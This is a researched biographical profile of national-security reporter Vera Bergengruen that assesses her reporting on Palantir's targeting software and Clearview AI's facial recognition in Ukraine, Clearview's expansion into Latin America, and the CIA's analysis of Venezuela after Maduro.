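# Vera Bergengruen: career and reporting on national security, military AI and disinformation

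## From the Miami Herald to The Wall Street Journal

Vera Bergengruen is a national security reporter at The Wall Street Journal in Washington. Before joining the paper in September 2024, she was a senior correspondent at TIME magazine, and she earlier worked for BuzzFeed News, the McClatchy newspaper group and the Miami Herald. She has covered the Pentagon, wars, espionage and political violence. She began covering artificial intelligence through this work, as armies, police forces and propagandists started to use it. Her articles on AI deal with technology companies in the Ukraine war, facial recognition and online influence campaigns.

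Bergengruen covers these subjects as a reporter, not as an advocate. A statement in her articles may be her own finding or something a company, official or critic told her, and readers need to distinguish between the two.

### Education and a late start

Bergengruen is originally from Uruguay and grew up in Chile, Germany, Mexico and Miami, according to Bloomberg CityLab's speaker biography, *Vera Bergengruen*. She graduated in 2007 from Ransom Everglades, a private school in Miami. She told the school in a question-and-answer feature that she had started ninth grade there only three years after moving to the United States and learning English. She credited a teacher, John King, with first noticing that she might be a good writer and working with her on her writing. At Dartmouth College she majored in government, focusing on international relations.

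As a child, Bergengruen wanted to write for National Geographic, and at school she downloaded BBC interviews to listen to. She told the school that she "took several detours" and was 26 when she got her first real reporting job. If she was the usual age when she left school in 2007, she turned 26 in about 2015 and went from that first job to The Wall Street Journal, through five employers, in roughly nine years.

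Asked what she likes about her work, Bergengruen said she enjoys being close to the biggest stories, including conflicts, elections, protests and "revolutions in politics and technology". She called it a privilege to question both powerful people and the ordinary people who live with their decisions, and said she was glad that her investigations sometimes led to lasting changes. She did not take a position in her answer on any of the technologies she has covered.

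### The Miami Herald, McClatchy and the Panama Papers

The fullest outline of her early jobs is in a staff memo of 12 September 2024, in which Damian Paletta, the Journal's Washington coverage chief, announced her hiring. Roush (2024), in *WSJ hires Bergengruen as DC reporter*, reproduced the memo for a business journalism news site. Paletta wrote that Bergengruen began at the Miami Herald, her hometown paper, and at its parent company McClatchy, covering subjects from hurricanes to Congress, the Defense Department and the White House.

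Bloomberg CityLab gives the same sequence of jobs in nearly the same words, including the mention of hurricanes. The two accounts therefore probably come from one text, perhaps her own biography, and count as a single source. They are good evidence for the order of her jobs and the subjects she covered, but they don't give dates for her moves between the Herald, McClatchy, BuzzFeed News and TIME.

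Both accounts also say she was on the team behind the Panama Papers, the largest project of her early career. The name refers to a leak of more than 11 million records from Mossack Fonseca, a law firm in Panama that set up offshore companies for clients around the world. People can use such companies to own bank accounts, yachts or paintings without their names becoming public. This is often legal, but it also helps people hide money from tax authorities, creditors or the police. Spokane Public Radio's *With Leak Of 'Panama Papers,' A Glimpse Of World's Fiscal Underbelly* (2016) opens by describing clients in the international art market, Africa's diamond trade and the Kremlin. The records also revealed information about the offshore holdings of a dozen current and former world leaders.

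No single newsroom could have read that much material. *The Panama Papers* (2024), an account from inside the investigation, describes how the information arrived slowly at first and then in large volume, and how the journalists decided to share the work. They worked with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a Washington organisation that coordinates reporting across borders, to assemble a network of nearly 400 reporters. The team had already investigated Caribbean tax secrecy, autocrats' Swiss bank accounts and Luxembourg's tax deals for global companies, but its members considered those stories small compared with the new leak.

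McClatchy and the Miami Herald were American partners in the project and shared its Pulitzer Prize with the consortium. The investigation won the 2017 prize for Explanatory Reporting and was also a finalist in International Reporting, according to *Jake Bernstein*, ICIJ's profile of one of its senior reporters. McClatchy's Washington bureau kept covering the subject, and when more of the law firm's files leaked, it published *New Panama Papers leak shows U.S. oddly inactive*. In that article, Clark Gascoigne of the FACT Coalition, which lobbies for financial transparency, argued that the United States was becoming more attractive to people with criminal money as Britain and other European countries acted against anonymous shell companies.

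Her share in the prize is harder to measure. Paletta and Bloomberg CityLab both say that she was part of the team, but neither credits her with a particular article or discovery. Calling her a "Pulitzer Prize-winning reporter" would overstate that evidence. It supports only that, early in her career, she worked on a project in which hundreds of people searched a very large set of leaked documents for names and connections.

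### BuzzFeed News and TIME

At BuzzFeed News, she was a national security and investigative reporter. In the memo Roush published, Paletta wrote that she covered the Pentagon and chased Russian spies "from South Dakota to Ecuador". Paletta was her new boss and wrote the memo to welcome her, so it is a friendly source, but it does show how her work changed. After moving between weather, Congress and the White House at McClatchy, she now regularly covered the military and foreign intelligence.

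At TIME, she had a broader remit as a senior correspondent, covering the overlap of national security, politics and technology, which Paletta called "the chaos beat". Her blog is also called *The Chaos Beat*. TIME's author page, *Vera Bergengruen*, still lists her as a member of its Washington bureau, although she has since moved to the Journal.

TIME lists fifteen items under Bergengruen's name between 15 April and 29 August 2024. Four are interview transcripts. Of the other eleven, three concern AI: one on state bills against AI-generated election content, one on OpenAI's account of foreign influence campaigns, and one on the facial-recognition company Clearview AI in Latin America. The remaining eight include two on Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign, one on how the United States helped defend Israel against Iran's attack, one on Kamala Harris's work on migration from Central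 America, and a long article on threats and physical attacks in American politics. Even in an election year full of talk about deepfakes, AI was about a quarter of what she published, and she usually covered it as part of an older subject such as elections or policing.

Two of the eleven were profiles of Latin American presidents. Bloomberg CityLab lists her articles from Argentina and El Salvador among her cover stories, along with one from Ukraine on technology companies in the war. Argentine President Javier Milei gave TIME an interview in Buenos Aires on 25 April 2024. The magazine published *Milei's Radical Plan to Transform Argentina* on 23 May and summed up his mission with his borrowed slogan, "Make Argentina Great Again".

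The profile of Nayib Bukele, president of El Salvador, followed on 29 August under the headline *How Nayib Bukele's 'Iron Fist' Has Transformed El Salvador*. Bukele had built his popularity on a crackdown on gangs, and TIME's summary described him as both authoritarian and arguably the most popular head of state in the world. On the social network Bluesky, Bergengruen instead presented the article as the story of how El Salvador "became a one-party state, controlled by a single man", and noted that Bukele had not given an interview to a foreign reporter for three years. The description is severe, and it is one of the few places where she characterises a subject in her own voice.

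TIME published the full interview alongside each profile, in English and Spanish. A profile quotes only part of an interview, and a head of state with a large following can complain that a hostile magazine cut his answers. The transcripts let a reader in Buenos Aires or San Salvador compare the article with what the president actually said.

Her TIME articles earned her two honours, one from the New York Press Club and the other, the Sigma Delta Chi Award, from the Society of Professional Journalists. Bloomberg CityLab also lists the society's Dateline Awards. Neither organisation says which articles won, so the awards reflect her general standing among journalists but do not confirm any particular finding of hers about AI.

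### The Wall Street Journal

Paletta announced in the memo that Bergengruen would join the Journal's national security team on 16 September 2024. The new post narrowed her subject again. She wrote her main articles on AI at TIME, while at the Journal she has written mostly about American power, at home and abroad, during Donald Trump's second term.

In one early example, she interviewed Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, in Helsinki on 31 July 2025 about his friendship with Trump, and the Journal published the piece in mid-August. The two men had bonded over golf, and Stubb had turned the friendship into a diplomatic channel. He told her that he could tell Trump what Europeans or Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were thinking, and then relay Trump's views to the Europeans. This account of the channel is Stubb's own, and the president of a small country has an obvious interest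 in appearing indispensable to both sides. Bergengruen described the relationship on Bluesky as "unexpected" and "high-stakes".

Her Bluesky posts from the second half of 2025 suggest that she covered a wider range of subjects. She shared Journal reports on armed National Guard soldiers in Washington, on federal agents whom the administration had moved from drug and sex-crime cases to immigration enforcement, and on a Pentagon order for a National Guard riot force in every state. Other posts were about possible American air strikes on Venezuela and the Venezuelan community near Miami. The posts show headlines without the authors' names, and reporters often share their colleagues' work, so the posts are weaker evidence of authorship than the articles themselves. In November 2025 she interviewed the researcher Alicia Wanless at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, about Wanless's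 book on competition over information, *The Information Animal*.

Venezuela became her most prominent subject at the start of 2026. On 3 January, American special forces captured the country's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face charges of narco-terrorism. Trump backed Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, to replace him. Many people had expected Washington to install the opposition, because Trump and his allies had long praised its leader, the Nobel Peace Prize winner María Corina Machado. Two days after the raid, Ward, Volz and Bergengruen reported part of the reason for Trump's choice in *CIA Concluded Regime Loyalists Were Best Placed to Lead Venezuela After Maduro*.

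Senior officials had commissioned a classified analysis from the Central Intelligence Agency on what would happen inside Venezuela if Maduro lost power. The analysts took no position on removing him and did not describe how he might fall. They concluded that Rodríguez and two other senior regime figures were best placed to run a temporary government and keep order in the short term. They expected Machado and her ally Edmundo González, widely seen as the real winner of the 2024 election, to struggle to establish themselves against hostile security services, drug-trafficking networks and political opponents.

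The reporters attribute all of this to unnamed sources and are careful about how many support each point. Two said that Trump had been briefed on the analysis. Some said that it was a factor in his choice of Rodríguez, though not that it was decisive. None could give the document's exact date, and they did not identify the other two officials in it. The reporters mention Interior Minister Diosdado Cabello and Defense Minister Vladimir Padrino as the most influential men after Rodríguez, but this is the reporters' own context and not part of the leak.

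Ward and colleagues also give a rival explanation from Juan Cruz, who handled Latin America in the White House during Trump's first term. Cruz told them that Trump had regarded the opposition as losers ever since it failed to bring Maduro down in those years. If so, the CIA told the president something he already believed, and its analysis may have changed little. Both explanations could be true, and the reporters do not choose between them. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, defended the administration's decisions as realistic and declined to discuss the assessment.

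Bergengruen returned to the story within two weeks, in a report with Volz and Vyas published on 16 January. *CIA Director Traveled to Caracas to Meet Venezuela's Delcy Rodríguez* described a two-hour meeting between CIA director John Ratcliffe and the new acting president. It was the first known visit by a senior American official since the raid, and the article credits The New York Times with reporting it first. An American official told the Journal that Ratcliffe had offered closer relations and economic cooperation, and had warned that Venezuela could not be a haven for drug gangs. Venezuela's information ministry did not respond, so the account of what was said comes only from the American side.

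Volz and colleagues reported the visit alongside two other events of the same day. Machado courted Trump in person in Washington, where she presented him with her Nobel Prize. Rodríguez, whom the CIA's analysis had favored over Machado, received Trump's spy chief in private but publicly defied Trump, telling cheering party loyalists that Venezuela had a right to relations with China, Russia, Cuba and Iran.

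By then Washington's attention was moving to Cuba. In a discussion that Hypermedia Magazine published in Spanish as *¿Será Cuba la próxima?* ("Will Cuba be next?"), Bergengruen, in Washington, and her Journal colleague José de Córdoba, in Mexico City, examined whether the administration could force out the island's communist government before the end of 2026.

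## Technology companies and AI in the Ukraine war

Bergengruen's main article on military AI grew out of two shorter reports from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Both dealt with officials who adapted everyday digital services for war, though neither was about AI. One of those officials, Mykhailo Fedorov, became the central Ukrainian figure in her later cover story.

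### The first reports, 2022

In March 2022, Bergengruen interviewed Fedorov, Ukraine's 31-year-old minister of digital transformation and the youngest member of Zelensky's cabinet. They spoke by video and through a translator while he was at an undisclosed location near Kyiv. He had just become famous abroad for asking Elon Musk on Twitter for satellite internet terminals and posting a photograph of a truckload of them less than 48 hours later. In TIME's *'It's Our Home Turf.' The Man On Ukraine's Digital Frontline*, he explained that the speed was partly for show, because his talks with Musk were already far advanced when he posted the request. He used the same mix of private negotiation and public shaming to press Apple, Google and others to restrict their services in Russia. His ministry also coordinated an "IT army" of some 300,000 volunteers, who defended Ukrainian networks and attacked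 Russian ones.

On 31 March, in *Ukraine is inventing a new way to fight on the digital battlefield* (2022), an interview for the public radio programme Fresh Air, Bergengruen called the ministry "kind of shockingly effective" at getting large technology companies to act, and gave much of the credit to the shaming. But she said the IT army looked to her more like a guerrilla force than an army. She had asked officials how many letters the ministry had sent to companies and how many targets it had given the volunteers, but they had no full count.

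Her second report, TIME's *We Became Like a Big Startup* (2022), came out in early April and describes the Kyiv city council's roughly 20-person IT team. Residents had used the city's app to pay parking tickets and utility bills. Within weeks the team had added air-raid warnings, a map of bomb shelters, and lists of pharmacies and shops that still had supplies. Requests for an internet connection came from more than 1,000 shelters through the app, and city officials told TIME that about 800 had received one. The team also used mobile-phone data to estimate how many people remained in Kyiv so the city could ration food.

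On 6 April she described another of these improvised tools in a television interview, PBS's *Armed With Cellphones, Ukrainian Civilians Fight Russia* (2022). The government had set up an automated account on the messaging app Telegram, where people could send sightings and photographs of Russian troops. Officials publicly thanked people whose tips had helped them hit tanks. Her 2024 article also mentions reports from Ukrainians on the ground, as one of the sources that feed targeting software.

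### How she reported the cover story

*How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* appeared on TIME's website on 8 February 2024, and the magazine put it on the cover with the line "The First AI War". The print version, *The War Lab*, ran in the 26 February issue and credited Leslie Dickstein and Simmone Shah alongside Bergengruen. The online version carries only Bergengruen's byline and credits Dickstein and Shah with additional reporting.

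The article is mainly about Palantir, an American data-analytics company whose software merges many data sources so that users can search and act on them. Palantir's early investors included the CIA's venture-capital arm, and its customers include the Pentagon, the FBI and the American immigration enforcement agency. On 2 June 2022 its chief executive, Alex Karp, became the first head of a major Western company to meet Zelensky in Kyiv after the invasion. He offered to open an office in Kyiv and supply software for Ukraine's defence. Palantir did not charge for the software, although its earnings data suggested that partner countries had contributed tens of millions of dollars towards the cost.

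In October 2023 Bergengruen met a Palantir employee at Krakow airport in Poland and travelled with the company into Ukraine in two armoured cars. In Kyiv she visited a shared office where Palantir's staff met Ukrainian officials in a room booked under a false name. A Ukrainian engineer at the company showed her the software, and another engineer spoke under a pseudonym. She met more than a dozen officials, several of whom showed her the tools their ministries used, and interviewed Fedorov again in his office. She discussed the trip that December on the Big Technology Podcast's *Palantir and Clearview Are Turning Ukraine's War Into an R&D Lab* (2023).

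This access strengthens the article but also limits it. Few reporters had seen the software at work in Kyiv, but Palantir chose what to demonstrate, and Fedorov's government wanted foreign investment and was advertising the country as a test site. Bergengruen tells readers about both interests. She notes the magazines near Fedorov's door with the message "Ukraine: Open for Business", and writes that Palantir was using the war to improve a reputation damaged by its work on government surveillance and immigration raids.

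### From raw data to a list of targets

The process she describes starts with collecting images from drones and satellites and reports from Ukrainians on the ground. Radar works through cloud, and thermal images can reveal troop movements and artillery fire. The sources differ in format, age and reliability, and until recently, she writes, analysing so much material would have taken hundreds of people.

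Ukrainian officials trained on a Palantir tool called MetaConstellation, which uses commercial data, including satellite images, to show a chosen area in near real time. Palantir's software then adds government data, some of it classified and some from Ukraine's allies. An officer can look at one combined picture instead of comparing drone video, satellite photographs and intelligence reports.

AI models then analyse the combined data and present the options they rank as most effective for striking enemy positions. Military officials can pass a position to field commanders or decide to attack it. Karp calls this part of a digital "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. In Bergengruen's account, people still decide whether to strike, but the software affects which options they see and in what order.

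Palantir told Bergengruen that the models learn and improve with each strike. This claim is the hardest to assess because she gives no error rate, strike count or comparison with officers working without the software. A demonstration can show that a system produces options quickly, but checking whether the options are good would require comparing them with what was actually at each location. Only people with access to military records could do that.

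*Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, examines the companies' role. The five researchers, most of them at Flinders University in Australia, point out that AI systems treat social media posts as neutral records of events, when frightened or angry people may have written them. The models also find probable patterns, not causes. If the input is skewed, a system that merges it quickly can give commanders a clear but wrong picture.

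### Schools, mines and the Brave1 market

Much of the technology officials showed Bergengruen was for civilian use. At the education ministry, Dmytro Zavgorodnii opened Palantir dashboards that mapped schools affected by air-raid alerts or power cuts, the state of nearby roads, and the time students would need to reach a shelter with wireless internet. The ministry planned to use the dashboards to decide how to keep schools open and where to send laptops.

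Yulia Svyrydenko, the economy minister, demonstrated a system for clearing land mines. Unexploded munitions endangered more than 6 million civilians and had made large areas of farmland unusable. The ministry used Palantir's software to combine dozens of data streams and decide where clearance would do the most good. Svyrydenko planned to bring 80% of the contaminated land back into economic use within ten years. Andriy Kostin, the attorney general, told Bergengruen that his prosecutors used the software to match war-crimes allegations with satellite images, troop movements, and photographs and videos posted online.

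For these uses, Bergengruen cited named officials who worked with the tools, which is better evidence than a company's word. Their accounts show that the ministries had the software and valued it, but not whether it kept more children in school or led to more fields being cleared. Most of the benefits the officials described were still in the future.

Fedorov and his deputy, Alex Bornyakov, also wanted a domestic industry. In the first months of the war they had accepted almost any help: cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, satellite terminals from Musk, and facial recognition from Clearview AI. Bornyakov recalled "no process", only chaos. From mid-2022 they asked for investment instead of donations and offered tax breaks to defence-technology companies. They soon had more proposals than they could handle, so they launched Brave1, an online platform where companies and ordinary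 Ukrainians could pitch military products.

Brave1 had received more than 1,145 submissions by the time of the article, and Fedorov's office said that hundreds were being tested on the battlefield. They included drones, radios that resist jamming, mine-clearing equipment, and AI software for transcribing Russian military jargon. These figures don't measure how many products worked well enough for the army to adopt. Even a trial had commercial value, though. Deborah Fairlamb, who runs a fund for Ukrainian start-ups, said that buyers at a recent European defence conference had ignored anything without "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it.

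### Who does most of the targeting?

Karp makes the article's boldest claim, that Palantir's software was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Bergengruen attributes the claim to him without endorsing it. Ukraine's military commanders could best confirm it, since they know which software was used to start each strike, and allied governments that share intelligence may be able to confirm part of it. None of the Ukrainian officials she quotes repeats the claim or says how much of the targeting Palantir's software handles.

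Nearly two years later, Bienvenue and colleagues repeated Palantir's claim in their study and added that "independent verification remains limited". They also described Delta, a rival system that Ukrainians developed. It began as a digital map and grew into a set of programs that most of Ukraine's military uses, from soldiers at the front to senior commanders. If most of the military does use Delta, Palantir's claim about "most of the targeting" can be true only under a narrow definition of that phrase.

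Karp has since made the claim harder to defend. In an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt in May 2026, he tried to reassure Germans that Palantir's customers keep control of their own data. He said that Ukrainians write and control almost all the code for air defence and targeting, and that "We have no access." The quotation appears in *Palantir's laboratory* (2026), an article in the anonymous newsletter Events in Ukraine, which is openly hostile to both Karp and the Ukrainian government. If Karp cannot see what the Ukrainians are doing, he is poorly placed to say what proportion of their targeting depends on his product. He may have known more in early 2024, when his staff were working closely with officials, but both statements helped him sell software. The earlier claim made the product sound indispensable, and the interview made the company sound harmless.

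The newsletter's author suspects that Palantir helps with higher-level planning, while units at the front use Delta. Fedorov's own description supports this. By May 2026 he was defence minister, and Events in Ukraine quotes his list of joint projects with Palantir: a system for analysing air attacks, AI for processing large volumes of intelligence, and technology for planning strikes deep inside Russia. He did not mention everyday artillery fire. In June, an article by Shevchenko (2026) for the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal drew on a CNN report to describe how Palantir had turned battlefield data into the "brain" of long-range strikes. These accounts make it likely that Palantir has a substantial role in intelligence analysis and long-range strikes, but they don't support the claim of "most".

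It is also unclear whether the software made much difference to the war. Bergengruen quotes Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's under secretary for buying and maintaining weapons, who told a conference in November 2023 that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much". He added that Silicon Valley would try to take credit anyway. LaPlante's job was to supply conventional weapons, so he had his own reasons to stress them, but conditions at the front supported his view. The Ukrainian counteroffensive had stalled, and both armies were still fighting mainly with artillery and tanks. In 2025, Bienvenue and colleagues similarly concluded that the strategic value of the data for Ukraine was difficult to determine and that precision targeting had not prevented devastating civilian casualties.

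### The laboratory after 2024

The description of Ukraine as a laboratory has held up better than Karp's claim. In January, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) described the Dataroom, a secure system in which Ukrainian defence companies can train and test their algorithms on battlefield data. Brave1 built it with Palantir. In May, Fedorov said that more than 100 companies were using it to train over 80 models meant to detect and intercept aerial targets, such as Russian attack drones. In 2024, "lab" mostly meant that companies tried out products near the front, but by 2026 they were also using data from the war to develop new ones.

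It is less clear who owns that data. Ukrainian officials had told Bergengruen that they wanted to keep battlefield data for their own industry, and one Palantir executive felt the message to foreign companies had become "you're lucky to be here". But according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*, public statements about the Dataroom do not specify the data rights or the commercial terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much Palantir gains from it.

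Fedorov's later career raises the same problem. Zelensky dismissed him as defence minister in July 2026, according to *Palantir-sjefen hjelper Fedorov* ("Palantir's boss helps Fedorov"), a report in the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen (Poensgen, 2026). *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing* (Murdoch, 2026) reported on 1 September that Karp was the first major investor in Fedorov's new business. *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm* (Gonzalez, 2026) said the deal might anger Ukraine's European supporters, because Ukrainian expertise would probably go to American firms. The official who had spoken most enthusiastically about foreign technology in Bergengruen's article was now in business with the head of its main supplier, though this does not show that he misled her in 2023, when he was a wartime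 minister.

One of Bergengruen's judgements has held up less well. In 2024 she wrote that Palantir's campaign to repair its reputation seemed to be working, and cited its new agreement with Israel's defence ministry as a sign of demand. In November 2026 Louis Mosley, who runs the company's business in Britain and Europe, said that support for Ukraine had become controversial in the United States and that support for Israel was causing a backlash in Europe (Mukhina, 2026, *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash*).

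Bergengruen wrote that this kind of warfare was still in its early stages, a more careful claim than the cover line, "The First AI War". Bateman and Manson (2026) used a similar label for a different conflict in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie podcast, which introduced the war in Iran as the first full-scale AI war fought by the United States.

### Companies with power over war

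The article's most lasting concern is who controls the technology. Bergengruen warned that technology companies could gain outsize power as independent actors, and that those most willing to flout legal and ethical norms might make the biggest breakthroughs. Rita Konaev of Georgetown University feared that the new tools would spread. She noted that most companies in Ukraine said they shared America's national security goals, but asked, "what happens when they don't?" Steve Blank, a technology veteran at Stanford University, told Bergengruen that no earlier war had relied on commercial products for most of its critical technology. He thought the genie was "out of the bottle" because anyone with money could buy these products.

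She also discussed the subject on the podcast Angry Planet, in an episode titled *How Palantir Is Using AI in Ukraine*. The producers end their description of the episode by asking what happens to invasive technology such as facial recognition once the fighting stops. Their question is close to Konaev's worry about "the day after" and to the privacy concerns in Bergengruen's article.

Bienvenue and colleagues develop the argument about private power. Arms manufacturers have long been private companies with shareholders, but once a government buys a tank, it can use the tank as it likes. A software company keeps control of its product, and its staff and systems become part of how an army makes decisions. Its share price may also depend on how successful it looks in the war. They cite Konaev herself on the danger that suppliers might change allegiance, so the study adds detail to her warning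 on that point but does not independently support it. They offer Delta as evidence that governments can resist, since it has allowed Ukraine to keep some control of its own.

The United States is becoming more dependent on technology companies. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, the Pentagon has made Palantir's Maven system, which helps commanders follow a battle and recognise targets, a "program of record". This status brings long-term funding.

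Konaev's question got an unexpected answer in 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic fell out with the US government. On 13 February The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon had access to Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (Méndez and Babu, 2026) summarizes the story and attributes it to the Journal without naming its reporters. Bergengruen covered the aftermath of the raid for the Journal, but that is no reason to credit her with this report.

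The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should set limits on the military's use of AI. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, the Pentagon wanted four AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A senior official told Axios that the boundaries of those categories were unclear and that the military could not negotiate every use with a supplier. He also claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about the raid in a way that implied disapproval, which Anthropic denied. The official admitted, however, that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because rival models were behind in specialised government work.

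The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

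## Clearview AI's facial recognition in Ukraine and Latin America

In the first weeks of the war, Clearview AI gave Ukraine free facial-recognition software, which identifies a person by comparing a photograph with a database of faces. Bergengruen's cover story on military technology mentions the company in only a few lines, but she wrote two other articles about it. TIME published the first, *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*, on 14 November 2023 with a Kyiv dateline. The second, from June 2024, is about Latin America, where the company was selling the same tool to police.

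Clearview started in 2017 with money from investors including Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, and had only 35 employees in 2023. It sold its service quietly to American police forces and federal agencies until The New York Times revealed its existence in 2020. Clearview soon faced lawsuits and fines, as well as demands from the websites whose photographs it had copied.

### How a search works

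Williams, Church and Butler (2025) described how Clearview's product works in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*, a British tribunal ruling. Automated crawlers search public web pages for photographs of faces. Clearview copies each photograph and related data, and its algorithms turn the face into a "facial vector", a set of numbers that describes its geometry. The company stores tens of billions of these faces in a searchable database. When an official uploads a photograph, the system looks for stored faces with similar vectors and returns a report of the closest ones.

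Clearview's search results link to the websites where the photographs appeared, so a search can reveal more than a name. In the American appeals court opinion *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Judge Hamilton (2026) noted that a search may also expose a person's relationships and political or religious affiliations.

The system measures how alike two faces are, and an official must decide whether they belong to the same person. A false match arises when a stranger's face scores highly. This is more likely when the uploaded picture is blurred, the face is injured, or the person has no photographs online but a lookalike does. A larger database is more likely to contain the right person, but it also contains more lookalikes.

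Officials can catch a mistaken identification by checking the result against documents or witnesses. If they trust the result without checking, they may arrest the wrong person. In a war, soldiers may detain a civilian at a checkpoint, or a family may be told that a living relative has died. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said officials should not use the technology as their only source of identification, according to Tech Newsday's *Ukraine Deploys Clearview AI's Facial Recognition* (2022).

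Bergengruen reports Clearview's claim that its algorithm can identify people with 99.85% accuracy, but she does not say which photographs the company tested. Even at that rate, about 345 of every 230,000 identifications would be wrong, and grainy battlefield pictures are harder to match than clear portraits.

### What Ukraine did with it

Leonid Tymchenko, Ukraine's deputy minister of internal affairs, spent the first month of the invasion in his office, scrolling through pictures of advancing Russian soldiers on Telegram. He told Bergengruen that when he ran some of the pictures through Clearview, which he called Ukraine's "secret weapon", it seemed to return an exact match every time, with the soldier's name, hometown and social-media profile. It often worked on dead soldiers whose eyes were closed or whose faces were partly burned.

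By November 2023, more than 1,500 officials in 18 government agencies were using the software, which had helped them identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials who had taken part in the invasion. Bergengruen repeated the two figures in her cover story three months later, attributing them to Ukrainian officials, so the cover story is not a separate count.

Clearview reported at least 350,000 searches in 20 months. Together, the two numbers imply about two identified Russians for every three searches, even though officials also used the tool to check Ukrainians who had lost their papers and to look for collaborators and missing children. A rate that high is possible because Clearview already held more than two billion images from Russian social media when the war began, but the officials may also have counted likely but unconfirmed matches. Bergengruen does not explain how they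 arrived at the total.

There is some outside evidence of the software's use, though on a smaller scale. In spring 2022, James Clayton of the BBC reported that the broadcaster had received evidence of more than a thousand cases in which Ukraine used Clearview to identify people, both living and dead.

Ukraine identified dead Russian soldiers partly to counter Russian denials of heavy casualties. The interior ministry set up a website called Poter.net, from the Russian for "no losses", where families could search for dead soldiers whom Clearview had helped to identify. It listed more than 71,000 Russians by 13 November 2023. Tymchenko also said that Russian troops had started covering their faces, even in summer, because they knew Ukraine could identify them, though soldiers have other reasons to wear masks.

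Igor Ponochovnyi, who heads the prosecutor's office for Crimea, gave Bergengruen smaller and more specific figures. He said his staff had struggled for years to identify the low-ranking members of a militia that helped Russia occupy the peninsula. With Clearview they quickly identified more than 70, whom the authorities could then arrest if they entered Ukrainian-held territory. His office also used family photographs from Russian social media to identify 198 children taken from Ukraine, confirm that they were in Russia or occupied territory, and identify their adoptive parents. These claims are easier to check than the total of 230,000 because each refers to a particular suspect or child. The article does not give the number of children who came home.

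Guards also used Clearview to look for infiltrators at checkpoints. The State Bureau of Investigation used it to identify Ukrainian business owners who were still working with Russian companies. The bureau also used it against drug dealers in cases unrelated to the war.

### What Clearview gained, and what its critics feared

Days after the invasion, Ton-That wrote to Ukrainian officials offering free access and training, and within weeks he was teaching a class of 85 police officers by video. The company gained a sympathetic example of how its product could be used, when many people in the West found that product disturbing. The product may also have improved. Ton-That told Bergengruen for the cover story that Ukrainian engineers had "definitely made our product a lot better". He did not say what they had changed, so it is unclear whether other customers now benefit from their work.

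Tetiana Avdieieva, a lawyer at the Kyiv group Digital Security Lab Ukraine, told Bergengruen that the authorities could use such services to persecute activists in peacetime, and that Russia might capture the tools along with Ukrainian infrastructure. Advocates also complained that officials were reluctant to explain how they used the software and how long they kept the data. Ukrainian civil-society groups feared that using Clearview could hurt the country's application to join the European Union, where several regulators had already acted against the company.

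Juan Espindola, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, called it "a slippery slope". He argued that governments at war can always justify wider use, and that after an invasion ends they can still point to a continuing threat.

Ton-That replied that facial recognition in war zones would save lives, and that people understood its value once they or someone close to them was in danger. That is a reasonable case for emergency use, but it does not answer Avdieieva's question about who would control the tool afterwards. Ukrainian officials had no plans to give it up. In April 2023 Fedorov suggested extending it to customs and banking, and Ton-That was considering an office in Kyiv.

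### From Kyiv to Latin America

TIME's *A Controversial Facial-Recognition Company Quietly Expands Into Latin America* (18 June 2024) opens with a trial that resembled Clearview's offer to Ukraine. In early March 2024, the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children (ICMEC), a Virginia nonprofit, brought investigators and prosecutors from ten countries to Ecuador for a five-day operation. Clearview gave them access to its database, and they searched it for faces from 2,198 images and 995 videos of child abuse, hundreds of them from cold cases.

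In three days they identified 110 victims and 29 offenders, and investigators then worked to confirm the matches. By 13 June the authorities had rescued at least 51 victims, according to ICMEC and officials. This is the best evidence in either article that the software works, because a rescue requires the police to find a real child. It is less clear how many victims the police would have found without Clearview. ICMEC's Guillermo Galarza Abizaid said that identifying a child normally took at least several days and sometimes years, but he had organised the event and wanted to hold a similar one in Kenya. Ton-That admitted that such operations were "partly a marketing thing".

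Clearview confirmed to TIME that it was operating in Brazil, Colombia, Chile, the Dominican Republic, and Trinidad and Tobago. It would not confirm court documents that also mentioned Mexico and Panama. The company had hired a sales team for the region and translated its tools into Spanish and Portuguese.

Officials in the five countries used the software to investigate crimes from credit-card fraud to bomb threats and murder, and to find missing people. The article names few of their agencies. One is the attorney general's office in the Dominican Republic, whose investigator Marino Abreu Tejeda had just returned from a raid to rescue four minors when Bergengruen reached him. Some other successes are harder to check. For example, Clearview said its software took less than 24 hours to identify the person behind a death threat against a Caribbean leader, but did not name the leader or the country.

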